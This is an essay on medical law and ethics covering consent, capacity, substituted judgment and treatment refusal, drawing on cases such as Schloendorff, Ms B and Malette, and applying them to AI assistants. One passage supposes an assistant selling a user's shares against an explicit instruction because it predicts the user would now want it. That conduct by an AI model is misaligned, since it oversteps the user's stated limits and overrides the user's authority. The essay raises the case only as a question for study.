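# Substituted judgment, best interests and treatment refusal in medical ethics as precedents for AI

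## How medicine decides for patients, and why AI raises the same question

Substituted judgment and best interests are the two main standards for making medical decisions for patients who cannot make their own. Under substituted judgment, the decision-maker tries to choose what the patient would have chosen, while under best interests they choose what is best for the patient. Neither standard applies to patients who can decide for themselves, who may refuse treatment even when all their doctors recommend it. Courts, legislatures and professional bodies developed these rules over more than a century, largely for people who were unconscious, very young or dying, or who had dementia. The rules are also relevant to AI systems that act for a user, because such a system must work out what the user wants when the user has not said.

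### Consent and battery

A patient's consent makes it lawful for a doctor to inject or cut them. Without it, the doctor commits battery, which means intentionally touching someone who has not agreed to it (older judgments often call this "assault" or "trespass"). Battery is separate from negligence, the wrong of carelessness, so a surgeon cannot defend against a battery claim by showing that the operation went well. In *Bonner v. Moran*, a case about surgery on a 15-year-old boy, an American court called an operation "a technical battery, regardless of its results", excused only by the patient's express or implied consent.

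The sentence lawyers quote most often on the subject comes from the Court of Appeals of New York's *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital* (1914). Mary Schloendorff entered the hospital in January 1908 with a stomach complaint. After some weeks the house physician found a lump, and a visiting surgeon advised an operation. By her account, the doctors said they could identify the lump only by examining her under ether. She agreed to the examination but told the house physician that there must be no operation. She repeated this to the night nurse and, the next day, to the doctor who gave the gas, and both reassured her. While she was unconscious, the surgeons removed a fibroid tumor. She then developed gangrene in her left arm and lost some of her fingers. The doctors and many of the nurses disputed her story, but the appeal judges had to assume it was true because the trial judge had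 directed a verdict for the hospital.

Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that every adult of sound mind has a right to decide "what shall be done with his own body", and that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault and owes damages. Schloendorff lost because she had sued the hospital, and Cardozo held that the surgeons and nurses were not its servants, so they alone were responsible for the wrong. The principle was not new, and Cardozo cited earlier rulings from Illinois and Minnesota. It also required less than the modern doctrine of informed consent, under which the doctor must first explain the risks and the alternatives. According to *Defining Consent*, a teaching text from LSU Law, consent historically meant only that the doctor got the patient's permission before starting.

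The patient set the limits of even this bare permission. Schloendorff had agreed only to an examination under ether. She had been in the hospital for weeks, but Cardozo wrote that she was a stranger to it as far as the operation was concerned.

### Capacity

Cardozo's phrase "sound mind" has since developed into the more exact idea of decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it must be made. A patient who has this ability is called capable, or "competent" in older texts. Capacity determines whether the patient's judgment counts or somebody else's does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* reports a rough consensus in medical ethics that physicians must in the end defer to a patient who has enough capacity for the decision in question.

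Because a finding of incapacity allows others to decide for a patient, lawmakers have made it hard to reach. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which governs England and Wales, requires everyone to assume that a person has capacity until someone establishes otherwise. Others must first take all practicable steps to help the person decide, and an unwise decision is not enough to show that they lack capacity. Capacity is also assessed separately for each decision. A comment on the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023), a model statute that American states may adopt, describes a patient who cannot follow a complex medical choice but knows, after a falling-out, that she no longer wants her sister to make choices for her.

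### The usual order of authority

A woman with failing kidneys may need dialysis, in which a machine cleans her blood several times a week. If she is capable of making the decision and refuses, the doctors do not start it, whatever her children think.

Now suppose a stroke has left her unable to decide. The doctors first look for an advance refusal, a kind of advance directive in which a person who can still decide refuses treatment for a time when she no longer can. People also use directives to name someone to decide for them, or to ask for treatment to continue; one of the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples begins "I am a fighter". If she left a valid refusal that covers dialysis in her present condition, the doctors follow it.

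If she left nothing of the kind, the decision passes to a surrogate, who may be a person she appointed, a relative the law names by default, or a court-appointed guardian. The surrogate must try to make the decision about dialysis that the woman herself would have made. The American Medical Association (AMA) advises physicians to help surrogates do this by drawing on her recorded preferences, her views about how life should be lived, the way she constructed her life story, and her attitudes to sickness and to particular procedures.

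Sometimes that evidence is missing, for example because nobody who knew the patient can be found, or because the patient is an infant who has never made a decision that could guide the surrogate. The surrogate then decides according to the patient's best interests, weighing the pain of the treatment, its likely benefit, any impairment it may cause, and the quality of life as the patient experiences it.

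*Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* presents this sequence of directive, substituted judgment and best interests as the standard view in most legal statutes, and adds that surrogates in practice often mix the considerations together. The usual defence of the sequence is that if doctors ought to respect a patient's choices while she can make them, they should keep respecting them as far as they can once she cannot, and should rely on a general view of her good only when they have nothing better. Each step relies less on what she decided. An advance refusal is still her own decision, though an old one. A substituted judgment is another person's reconstruction of what she would choose, and a best-interests decision made by people who don't know her may not reflect her views at all.

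Emergency treatment falls outside this order. If an ambulance brings in a man who is unconscious and bleeding, with no papers and no relatives, the surgeons operate. Cardozo allowed for this right after his famous sentence, making an exception for an unconscious patient who needs surgery before consent can be obtained. The legal ground is necessity, which permits urgent treatment when the patient can neither give nor withhold consent, and doesn't require anyone to claim to speak for the patient. Schloendorff was also unconscious during her operation, but the doctors had anesthetized her themselves, and by her account she had already told them she didn't want surgery.

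### American and English law

Legal systems agree more about patients who can make their own decisions than about surrogates. Many American states rank substituted judgment first. Under the Uniform Law Commission's model act, a surrogate must follow the patient's directive and other known goals, preferences and wishes. The surrogate may turn to best interest only if there is no directive and the patient's wishes cannot reasonably be discovered. Even then, the surrogate must give primary consideration to what the patient is communicating now, in words or otherwise, so signs of pain during a treatment count against it. Under the *2024 Hawaii Revised Statutes*, a surrogate whom the patient did not choose must similarly put the patient's wishes first and apply best interest if those wishes are unknown or unclear.

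England uses a single test, the person's best interests. It binds anyone who acts or decides for a person without capacity, including an attorney the person chose in advance. A carer who takes reasonable steps to check capacity, and reasonably believes the act is in the person's best interests, is no more liable than if the person had had capacity and consented. The test does not apply to valid advance refusals, so a doctor cannot use best interests to override one. According to the official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the Act does not define best interests because the term must cover so many kinds of acts and decisions. The Act instead lists things to consider, including the person's past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced the decision.

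English judges have insisted that this approach differs from substituted judgment, though the list looks much like it. In the 1993 *Bland* case, about a man in a persistent vegetative state, Lord Goff said that substituted judgment, the test most American courts used, was not part of English law. *Mental Capacity Law, Autonomy, and best Interests*, an article critical of how later judges have applied *Bland*, quotes Mr Justice Baker making the same point under the 2005 Act, that a judge must consider what the patient would have wanted but decide on best interests.

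Other writers think the contrast is exaggerated. *Can 'Best Interests' derail the trolley?* calls it a false dichotomy and cites Lady Hale, who held in *Aintree v James* that decision-makers should put themselves in the patient's place and ask what his attitude to the treatment would be. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2020), in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, say that British law combines the two standards and that American states are moving towards best interests. However, neither the 2023 model act nor the Hawaii statute fits that trend well.

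The American and English approaches still differ on whether a good prediction of the patient's choice binds the person deciding for her. Suppose everyone who knew the woman with failing kidneys agrees that she would have refused dialysis, but she never wrote that in a directive. Under the American model act, her surrogate must refuse for her. An English decider must give the same prediction serious weight but could still, in principle, decide in favour of dialysis.

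### Actual, implied and hypothetical consent

People use the word "consent" for three different things, and arguments about acting for others often slide from one to another.

Actual consent is permission that a person gives. A nurse asks whether she may take some blood, and the patient says yes.

Implied consent is permission that others infer from what a person does, such as silently rolling up a sleeve and holding out an arm. The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts considered a similar gesture in *O'Brien v. Cunard S.S. Co.* (1891). Mary O'Brien, a steamship passenger, stood in line for smallpox vaccination and told the ship's surgeon that she had been vaccinated before. He could see no mark and insisted on doing it again. She raised her arm, was vaccinated, and took the certificate that would spare her quarantine on landing. She later sued for battery and lost, because by accepting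 the vaccination without complaint she had given the surgeon permission. The casebook publisher H2O titles the case "The Silent Vaccine Objector" and asks whether people should have to respect inner wishes that a person's behavior does not reflect. The court did not require this of a surgeon whose patient had raised her arm.

Hypothetical consent is the claim that a person who has not agreed to something would agree if asked. For example, if it starts to rain while you are at work, a neighbor might take your washing off the line. You never gave permission, even implicitly, but the neighbor assumes, probably rightly, that you would have said yes.

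Actual and implied consent are based on something the person did, whereas hypothetical consent is based on someone else's prediction of what the person would agree to. Philosophers dispute whether such a prediction can justify anything by itself. Substituted judgment also depends on a prediction, but the law assigns that prediction to an identifiable surrogate who has duties to the patient, and only once the patient has lost the capacity to answer.

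### The question for AI assistants

Some researchers want software to predict what patients who can no longer answer for themselves would choose. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, reviewed 16 publications on such tools, which would use either data about similar people or the patient's own records and past decisions. At the time of the review, nobody had built one that worked in clinical practice.

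AI assistants raise the problem of deciding for others even when those people can speak for themselves. An assistant that books travel, answers mail or manages an account has to infer what the user wants wherever the instructions leave gaps. Much of its usefulness comes from this, since a user who had to spell out every detail might as well do the job alone. But an assistant could come to treat an inferred wish as if the user had given permission. It could even do so after the user has objected, because it predicts that the objection no longer matches what the user wants. Doctors have long faced both temptations, and the question is which of the rules that restrain them should also restrain an assistant.

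Suppose a user holds shares in a single company and has given an assistant access to the brokerage account. Before a long flight, the user tells the assistant not to sell the shares. The price collapses while the user is offline. Based on years of the user's messages and past trades, the assistant predicts with high confidence that the user would now want to sell. Waiting may increase the loss, but selling would violate the user's instruction, and the price may recover before the plane lands. The user is still able to decide and is only out of reach for some hours. The user has not consented to a sale, and nothing they have done implies consent.

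## Refusal by a patient who can decide

Bob is in the hospital after a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. His doctor explains that the operation to place it has small risks and large benefits. He understands her but refuses because he doesn't think the surgery is worth the risk. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, assumes everyone agrees that the doctor must not operate, though she may try to change Bob's mind. The philosophical puzzle is how his refusal supports that conclusion.

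On Groll's account, a capable patient's refusal is like an order that only the patient can give. He calls it "structurally decisive", meaning that it takes the patient's own good out of the doctor's deliberations, however much good the treatment would do. A doctor might instead treat Bob's refusal as a very strong consideration, weigh it against the benefits of the tube, and operate if the benefits were large enough. Groll thinks a doctor who reasons this way fails to respect Bob even if she doesn't operate, because she spares him the surgery only after judging that having his way is good for him.

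Groll contrasts Bob with Carl, who needs the same tube and also refuses it. Carl is confused about where he is, doesn't understand the risks and benefits, and believes his doctor is conspiring against him. He has never been able to make such decisions, so he has left no earlier instructions. His surrogate may still decide against the tube because he so clearly doesn't want it, for instance if forcing it on him would do more harm than good. But the surrogate is weighing Carl's wishes as part of what is good for him, and other considerations could have outweighed them.

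### The argument and its premises

Set out in steps, the case for obeying Bob runs as follows.

1. A capable adult has authority over what others do to his body.
2. He keeps that authority whether or not he uses it wisely.
3. The expected benefit of a treatment to the patient shows, at most, that refusing it is unwise.
4. So the expected benefit cannot cancel his refusal.

English judges have mostly treated the first premise as a starting point. The High Court's *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002) collects several of their statements, including Lord Goff's that every person's body is inviolate. Lord Donaldson admitted that society has an interest in preserving life, but held that the individual's right is ultimately paramount. That is closer to a ruling than a reason, and a better reason is that somebody has to have the final say about Bob's body, and nobody has a stronger claim to that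 say than Bob, who will undergo the surgery and live with the result.

Groll is unsure that a right of this kind explains every case. He imagines an employer, Eleanor, who bans trans fats from the company cafeteria for her employees' own good, even though they have all objected. He thinks she acts wrongly, but talk of the employees' rights seems out of place to him. He suggests that she is wrong because she acts partly on the belief that they are likely to judge badly. He does find it natural to appeal to a right when a patient refuses surgery. The first premise is therefore strongest in cases that concern the body.

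The second premise has strong support in the cases. Lord Donaldson held that a patient's reasons may be "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". In the Court of Protection's *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015), the judge added that the patient need not justify the decision to anyone. If a refusal bound doctors only when it was wise, the authority would belong to whoever judged its wisdom. But the law does take this authority away from people who lack capacity, and a patient who barely passes the test may reason hardly any better than one whose refusal is weighed against other considerations because they barely fail it. Any rule that gives a decision to one person rather than another has a cutoff like this, and Carl's case makes the difference in treatment smaller, since his wishes still count for a lot. Even so, a great deal depends on the test of capacity.

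A critic could accept the first two premises and deny the third, arguing that Bob's authority is real but is outweighed when enough is at stake, as a promise to meet a friend is outweighed by the need to save a drowning stranger. The comparison fails because the stranger has a claim of her own, whereas the only person who stands to gain from Bob's surgery is Bob, who has refused it. Groll makes the related point that it makes sense to obey a demand while knowing that no good will come of it, but not to believe a claim on somebody's authority while knowing it to be false.

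He leaves open whether the reason patients should have this authority is that the practice does good overall. Someone who thinks so must explain why a doctor should respect a refusal even when she is sure that it will kill her patient. The most plausible explanation is that doctors who are sure are sometimes wrong.

### Re C and the tests of capacity

C was 68 and had chronic paranoid schizophrenia. He had spent almost thirty years in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital, when staff noticed his swollen leg in September 1993. The leg turned out to be gangrenous. According to *The Right to Choose* (1994), a commentary on the case, the surgeon put C's chances of survival without an amputation below the knee at 15 percent at best. C said he would "rather die with two feet than live with one". The surgeon booked the operation, hoping C would change his mind, but later made it clear that he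 would not operate without C's consent. C did agree to a smaller operation to remove the dead tissue, which succeeded, and the immediate danger passed.

The hospital would not promise never to amputate, so C asked the High Court for an injunction. His own psychiatrist firmly believed that he was unable to make the decision. An outside psychiatrist thought he was able to, because although C had delusions of persecution, nothing suggested that he blamed his doctors for the state of his leg. The outside psychiatrist also thought that the more impaired a patient is, the less his autonomy should weigh against the preservation of life, a kind of weighing that Groll rejects.

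Mr Justice Thorpe preferred the outsider's evidence but asked a yes-or-no question, whether C's illness had left him unable to sufficiently understand the nature, purpose and effects of the amputation. According to The Independent's *Law Report* (1993), he divided decision-making into three stages: taking in and retaining the information, believing it, and weighing it to reach a choice. He found that C had managed all three and granted an injunction against the proposed amputation and any future ones.

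American clinicians more often use four abilities, which the psychologist Thomas Grisso and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum set out. *Assisted dying requests from people in detention*, a literature review, reports a broad consensus on them, and *Suicide risk assessment* defines them one by one:

- Understanding is the ability to comprehend the relevant information, including the options and their risks and benefits.
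- Appreciation is the ability to apply that information to one's own situation. A man may understand that gangrene kills and still not accept that it could kill him.
- Reasoning is the ability to weigh the options against each other and give a coherent and plausible rationale for the choice.
- Expressing a choice is the ability to communicate a clear and consistent decision.

England has had a statutory test of capacity since the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. Section 1 sets out a presumption of capacity, a duty to help people decide, and a rule against treating a person as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision". The word "merely" allows an odd choice to prompt an assessment, but not to decide the result by itself.

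Section 2 of the Act defines capacity in relation to a particular decision at the time it arises. A person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, even a temporary one, makes him unable to make that decision. An assessor cannot infer incapacity simply from the person's age or appearance, or from a condition or behavior that might lead to unjustified assumptions. The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not.

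Under section 3 of the Act, a person is unable to decide if he lacks any one of four abilities: to understand the relevant information, to retain it, to use or weigh it in making the decision, or to communicate the decision by any means. He counts as understanding the information if he can follow an explanation in simple language or with pictures, and he need only retain it for a short time. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way and of not deciding.

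The Act has no separate requirement of belief, as Thorpe's test did, or of appreciation. A patient who can repeat what his doctors told him but thinks it doesn't apply to him fails the Act's test only if he cannot use or weigh the information.

### Ms B

C's refusal had become much less dangerous by the time he reached court, but Ms B's would almost certainly lead to her death. She was a senior social worker, 43 years old when her case was heard. In February 2001 a bleed in her spinal cord paralyzed her from the neck down and left her dependent on a ventilator. She had written a living will in 1999, but her doctors told her it was not specific enough to cover ventilation. In April 2001 her solicitors formally instructed the hospital to stop ventilating her.

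A psychiatrist found on April 10 that Ms B had capacity, and a second agreed the next day. Staff began preparing to turn off her ventilator and agreed with her that she would have three days to say goodbye to her family and friends. Then the second psychiatrist amended her report to say that Ms B lacked capacity, and the first amended his to match. In August an independent reassessment found that she had capacity. The hospital accepted this finding but kept the ventilator on.

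Her doctors could not bring themselves to switch off the ventilator, and one felt that Ms B was asking her to kill. They offered a compromise, "one-way weaning", in which they would reduce the number of ventilator breaths over about three weeks and not increase it again if she failed to cope. The medical evidence gave her less than a 1 percent chance of breathing unaided. Ms B expected that weaning would lead to a slow death from infection, and she refused it. The judge, Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, wrote with some sadness that the program seemed designed to help the staff and not the patient.

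A spinal surgeon who gave evidence against Ms B accepted that she was mentally competent but thought she could not give informed consent, because she had never experienced rehabilitation and might need two years to learn what life could be like. He had known patients who asked to die soon after an injury and were later grateful that doctors had ignored them, although none of those in his study had gone home still on a ventilator. The judge thought his advice was probably excellent for most such patients. But experience of rehabilitation could not be a legal condition for informed consent, because a patient would then have to undergo rehabilitation before she could refuse it, and people often have to make grave decisions without having lived through the consequences. Ms B also said that once she was in a rehabilitation unit, it would be very hard to get anyone to withdraw the ventilator if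 her views had not changed.

The High Court declared that Ms B had been capable of deciding about her treatment since August 8, 2001, and that the hospital trust had treated her unlawfully from then on. The Independent's *Miss B* reported damages of £100. Butler-Sloss told her that she was free to change her mind and would have a lot to offer if she did.

### Dax Cowart

In the summer of 1973, a propane explosion in Texas killed Dax Cowart's father and burned more than two-thirds of Cowart's body. It left him blind and without the use of his hands. For over a year he refused the excruciating treatment for his burns, and doctors gave it to him anyway. They disregarded his pleas on the grounds that he was incompetent, according to Winslade in *A Tribute for Dax Cowart (1947-2019)*. Yet two psychiatrists had found him competent. Cowart said the hospital had called in the first of them to have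 him declared incompetent.

Cowart became a lawyer. In a 1996 public conversation with the law professor Robert Burt, published as *Confronting Death*, he described himself as happier than most people and said he had been wrong to think that a life with his injuries would not be worth living. Even knowing this, he said, he would still want the freedom to refuse treatment and die. He wasn't grateful to anyone who had fought his request. He argued that calling the doctors right because things turned out well left out the pain he had gone through to get there.

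Cowart misjudged his future but still thought the decision had been his to make, which shows that the two questions can have different answers, though one man's view cannot show what other survivors would think. A defender of his doctors can reply that he would have lost more than forty years of life. That is a strong reason for trying to persuade a patient like Cowart, and Burt built his case on it. Burt accepted that the choice is finally the patient's, but thought a doctor who hears "no" should ask why, introduce the patient to people with similar disabilities, and argue strenuously if need be. It was harder to say when the arguing must stop. Cowart would have allowed a day at most for a patient in pain like his, and perhaps weeks or months, but not years, for a patient without such pain.

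Cowart gave an example of persuasion that worked. He had refused surgery on his hands because earlier operations had hurt so much. A medical student who visited him every day asked about his reasons and got him to talk to the director of the burn ward, who promised proper pain relief. Cowart then agreed to the surgery, and the director kept his word. Elsewhere in the hospital, he had found it hard to exercise his right to refuse treatment. Staff would not let him telephone a lawyer, and a letter he dictated to a nurse for his uncle turned up in his doctor's file.

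### When doctors dislike the choice

If a capable patient's refusal is final, a doctor who wants to treat can do so only by finding the patient incapable. The protection therefore depends on the capacity assessment, and two cases give reason to worry about how it is made. In C's case, Thorpe rejected the evidence of C's own psychiatrist partly because nobody had told her that the danger had receded, and he thought her belief that C was about to die had influenced her view of his capacity. In Ms B's case, one of the expert psychiatrists "looked throughout for reasons to demonstrate that she was not competent", in the judge's words, before accepting that she was. Another, Tom Sensky, observed that her doctors had started from her decision and reasoned backwards to her competence.

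The courts' record was not reassuring either. *The Right to Choose* points out that judges had found the patient unable to decide in every case of this kind from 1989 until C's. This pattern is weaker evidence of paternalism than it seems, because many of those patients plainly were unable to decide, and a case seldom reaches court unless somebody doubts the patient's capacity. But one of them was a woman of normal intelligence who had refused blood under her mother's influence, and the commentary suggests that the court preferred paternalism in a borderline case.

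"Use or weigh" is probably the part of the English test most open to abuse, because a patient who gives little weight to staying alive can seem unable to weigh the information. Sensky answered that the weight a person gives to competing factors is itself part of deciding. Butler-Sloss built this into her guidance, which says that an unusual refusal may reflect different values rather than a lack of competence, and that doctors must not let strong disagreement cloud their judgment. She also told hospitals to resolve doubts quickly, to involve the patient in choosing any outside expert, and to go to court if nothing else settled the matter.

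Rules like these do sometimes change the outcome. In the Court of Protection's *King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C* (2015), the judge accepted that a woman's refusal of dialysis could be called unwise, but held that the hospital had not proved that she lacked capacity. However, rules applied by a judge help only patients whose cases reach court. In earlier cases, Ms B and a different patient known as C had solicitors and had to bring the proceedings themselves, while Cowart could not get to a telephone to call a lawyer.

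### The sliding scale

Lord Donaldson held that "the more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required". Philosophers call this a sliding scale, and it has two versions. In the first, the required ability rises with the risk, so a patient may have enough ability to refuse a flu shot but not a heart operation. In the second, the required ability stays the same, but the assessor needs more evidence that the patient has it as the risk rises. *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, a review of 41 publications, found that 22 supported the first version, 12 supported only the second, and 7 supported neither.

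The main argument for a standard of competence that rises with the danger is that doctors may either let an incapable patient come to harm or overrule a capable one. The first error gets worse as the danger grows, so it seems sensible to guard against it more. Supporters add that people already judge competence this way in ordinary life.

The most common objection is that a patient could then be competent to consent to a treatment and, at the same time, incompetent to refuse it. For example, a mildly confused woman with appendicitis might pass the test for consenting to surgery, which is fairly safe, but fail the test for refusing it, which could kill her. Some defenders accept this result, since consenting and refusing involve different reasoning. Others hold that a refusal gives doctors a reason to check capacity, but that their finding must apply to both consent and refusal. Mark Wicclair,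 a persistent critic, argues that varying the standard with the risk makes the ban on overruling competent patients nearly meaningless, because anyone who thinks the risk too great can call the patient incompetent.

The standard for capacity does seem to vary in practice. In *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study, several hospital psychiatrists described raising it when the stakes were high. In one case, an assessor had found that a woman with anorexia and trouble swallowing lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. A psychiatrist found her capable after a speech therapist clarified that certain foods were less likely to choke her than staff had thought.

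Wicclair's objection seems right against this version. If a patient's abilities have not changed, news about choking risks should not change whether she is judged to have them, although it may change what she needs to understand. Checking capacity more carefully before accepting a dangerous refusal is much easier to defend. English law presumes capacity, so an assessor may look harder for signs of incapacity when a life is at stake but cannot make the patient prove her competence to a higher standard.

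### Danger to others and compulsory psychiatric treatment

The argument for obeying Bob rules out only his own good as a reason to override him. Protecting other people can still be a reason, so a patient with a dangerous infection may refuse medicine and still have to stay in isolation. Similarly, passengers on Mary O'Brien's ship who had no vaccination certificate faced quarantine on landing. John Stuart Mill drew this distinction when he held that society may use power over someone against his will only to prevent harm to others. *Can identity-relative paternalism shift the focus from the principle of autonomy?* (2023) describes this view as almost axiomatic in bioethics.

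Compulsory psychiatric treatment is harder to reconcile with the argument. England's Mental Health Act 1983 allows doctors to treat a detained patient's mental disorder without consent, in some circumstances even if the patient is capable of deciding, and for the patient's own sake as well as other people's. C, a patient at Broadmoor, could refuse an amputation because gangrene is not a mental disorder, but his right to refuse drugs for schizophrenia was much weaker. Courts have since narrowed the gap a little. *Detained patients and the right to refuse treatment* comments on a 2001 appeal by a man who had spent 34 years in Broadmoor. It reports that the judges greatly strengthened such patients' right to refuse by applying the Human Rights Act 1998, but left many questions open.

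*Suicide risk assessment* describes a proposal by the psychiatrists Large and Ryan to let doctors coerce a suicidal patient only if the patient lacks decision-making capacity, however high the risk appears. That would bring psychiatry into line with the rest of medicine. The present law can be defended as protection for other people when a patient is dangerous to them. But when a patient who is capable of deciding endangers only himself, the law makes an exception that the general argument cannot justify.

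### Refusing treatment and demanding it

A patient's authority over his body doesn't extend to his doctor's time or skill. Bob can forbid the feeding tube, but he could not order a surgeon to put one in. The usual view is that patients may choose among the treatments that professionals consider appropriate, or refuse them all. Groll explains the difference by noting that a doctor may have reasons for declining that have nothing to do with Bob, such as the needs of other patients. Under the account of authority that Groll examines, Bob can still insist that the doctor not decline purely for his own good when he has decided otherwise. This would give patients more say than the usual view does, since doctors often turn down requests because the treatment would harm the person asking.

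The judges treat Ms B's request to stop her ventilator as a refusal, although it resembles a demand because somebody had to act on it. They reason that each day of ventilation is a further intrusion on the body that needs the patient's consent. Lord Goff held that a patient who declines life support in this way does not commit suicide, and that the doctor who complies does not assist one. Ms B still could not require any particular doctor to stop the ventilator, and she told the court that she respected a doctor's right to say "I personally will not do it". She was angry that the hospital would not give her access to anyone who would. Butler-Sloss agreed with her on both points, saying that doctors who cannot carry out a capable patient's refusal have a duty to find others who will. By the time of the hearing, a professor of intensive care at another hospital had offered Ms B a bed.

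## Refusing blood in advance

Ms B's doctors thought her 1999 living will was too vague to cover a ventilator, but she could still speak, so she refused again. An unconscious patient can't repeat, clarify or change an earlier refusal, so other people must decide whether it still holds.

Many of the leading cases concern Jehovah's Witnesses, a Christian denomination that reads the biblical command to "abstain from blood" as forbidding transfusions. Its members accept most other treatment and want to get well, so their cases raise the question of refusal separately from any wish to die. But a transfusion is quick and routine and may save a life, so doctors find it very hard to withhold.

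### Malette v. Shulman

On June 30, 1979, a car carrying Georgette Malette, 57, hit a truck head-on. The crash killed her husband, who was driving, and left her unconscious and bleeding heavily from the head and face. An ambulance took her to the hospital in Kirkland Lake, Ontario, where David Shulman, a family doctor on emergency duty, started her on fluids that contain no blood, the standard first step.

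At about this time a nurse found a card in Malette's purse. It was in French and had her signature, but it was not dated or witnessed. On it she asked, as a Jehovah's Witness, to be given no blood "under any circumstances". She added that she fully realized the implications and would accept substitutes.

Malette's blood pressure then fell sharply. Shulman knew what was on the card, but he gave her the transfusions himself and took full responsibility for them. About three hours later her daughter arrived, told him that her mother would not want blood, and signed a document forbidding it. He refused to stop. Malette made a very good recovery, went home in August, and later sued.

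Shulman had four doubts about the card. Malette might have changed her religion since signing it. Her family or friends might have pressed her to sign. Perhaps nobody had explained the risks to her. And she might have changed her mind if she had been awake and a doctor had told her she was about to die.

The trial judge found that Shulman had treated Malette competently and that the transfusions "may well have been responsible for saving her life". He still held Shulman liable for battery and awarded her $20,000. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld both the liability and the award.

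Justice Robins, who wrote the judgment, explained that doctors may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency because they can assume she would want help. A doctor who knows the patient has refused cannot assume this. Shulman's lawyer argued that a refusal counts only if a doctor has first explained the risks of the actual emergency. Robins replied that Malette had written her instructions for situations when nobody could advise her, so the lack of advice could not cancel them.

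Robins agreed with the trial judge that Shulman's doubts were honest but not "rationally founded" on the evidence. The card was clearly worded and concerned a single procedure that any layperson understands. Health workers commonly knew what Witnesses believed about blood, and nobody questioned that the card was hers. Nothing suggested that she had left her faith or signed under pressure. Robins took her carrying the card as proof that she still meant it.

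This last inference is the weakest part of the judgment, since people carry old cards for years without thinking about them, and Shulman's side did ask whether she knew the card was still in her purse. But doubt about whether she would have changed her mind could not have excused Shulman. The same doubt would have remained if she had signed the card that morning, and only waking her could have settled it. If such doubt were enough to override an advance refusal, these refusals would bind doctors only when they were unnecessary, because the patient was awake and could refuse in person.

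Robins said that Shulman could have treated Malette like any other emergency patient if there had been real evidence that the card did not express her wishes. The defense complained that doctors would now face a lawsuit whatever they did, but Robins held that a doctor who obeys such a card is not liable, because Witnesses who choose to carry one must accept the consequences. The defense also asked for token damages because the care and the result had been good. Robins saw some force in this but let the award stand, because the transfusions had caused Malette mental and emotional suffering.

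### Re T

Two years later, an English court allowed doctors to transfuse a patient who had refused blood three times in one day. This is the case in which *The Right to Choose* suggested that the judges may have preferred paternalism. The patient, Miss T, was about 20 and 34 weeks pregnant when she was in a car accident. Within days she had pneumonia and severe pain, and was taking pethidine, a narcotic. Her mother was a fervent Witness, but her father rejected the faith and Miss T had never been baptized into it.

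On Sunday, July 5, 1992, after some time alone with her mother, Miss T told a nurse "out of the blue" that she did not want a transfusion. That night she went into labor and an ambulance took her to the maternity unit, again with only her mother beside her. She then told a midwife, and after that a doctor, that she did not want blood. She asked the doctor whether he could use other things, "like sugar solutions". He said he could, though they carried oxygen less well, and that a Caesarean section did not often require blood. She signed a refusal form that nobody had read to her or explained.

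Her baby was stillborn, and she became critically ill with a lung abscess. Her father and her boyfriend went to a judge, who heard them at his lodgings late at night and allowed a transfusion. At a fuller hearing two days later, the doctor withdrew his earlier evidence that she had not been fully rational. The judge now found that she had been capable of deciding and that her mother had not overborne her will. But he concluded that she had never refused blood for an emergency like this one, which the staff had led her to think would not arise.

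In *Re T* (1992), the Court of Appeal confirmed that the transfusions were lawful, though two of the three judges would have gone further. Lord Donaldson saw abundant evidence that T had been unfit to decide and that her mother's influence had in any case invalidated her refusal. Lady Justice Butler-Sloss left the finding of capacity alone but thought the mother's influence was enough to invalidate the refusal. Donaldson had no objection to strong persuasion, provided the patient means what she says and isn't only saying it "for a quiet life". A patient who is tired and in pain finds persuasion harder to resist, and religious arguments carry extra force when they come from a parent.

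Donaldson also explained how doctors should interpret a refusal that a patient can no longer clarify. The refusal may depend on an assumption, such as that an effective substitute for blood exists, and it lapses if that assumption is false. Doctors may therefore ask whether the patient meant the refusal to cover what has since happened, but they must not conclude that the patient would reverse it if able to speak now. Donaldson said that would "deny his right of decision".

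The two are easy to confuse. The trial judge had relied on the father's statement that he had no doubt his daughter would take blood rather than die. This could be evidence of what she meant on the Sunday, when staff were telling her not to worry, or it could be the kind of prediction that Donaldson ruled out. The decision seems right because other evidence about the refusal itself supported the same conclusion, especially her question about sugar solutions and the misleading answer she received.

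Donaldson contrasted Miss T with Malette, whose card clearly covered every situation. Even so, his colleague Butler-Sloss did not believe an English court would have awarded Malette damages. Another colleague, Lord Justice Staughton, thought the doctor would have been liable, but for a smaller sum.

### Validity and applicability

Under current English law, an advance refusal is valid if it is still the patient's decision, and applicable if it covers the proposed treatment in the present circumstances.

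A young woman known as AE had signed a printed Jehovah's Witness form refusing blood absolutely and irrevocably. By the time she needed a transfusion, she had rejected that faith and turned to Islam. In the High Court's *HE v Hospital NHS Trust and Another* (2003), Mr Justice Munby confirmed that a capable adult's advance refusal stays binding after she loses capacity, but he held that AE's was no longer binding. *Advance Decisions* (2012), a paper from the English barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, explains that her change of religion had removed the assumption behind her refusal. The word "irrevocable" made no difference, because Munby held that nobody can give up the freedom to change their mind. He also held that a person can revoke even a written refusal orally.

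He also held that the law presumes a person was capable when she signed, so anyone who disagrees must prove she was not. But those who rely on the refusal must show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it still holds, and any remaining doubt counts in favor of preserving life. Robins had started from the opposite presumption in Ontario, where a card like Malette's stands unless there is evidence against it. AE's refusal would have failed under either rule, but the two rules would give different results for a card signed years ago by someone about whom nothing more is known.

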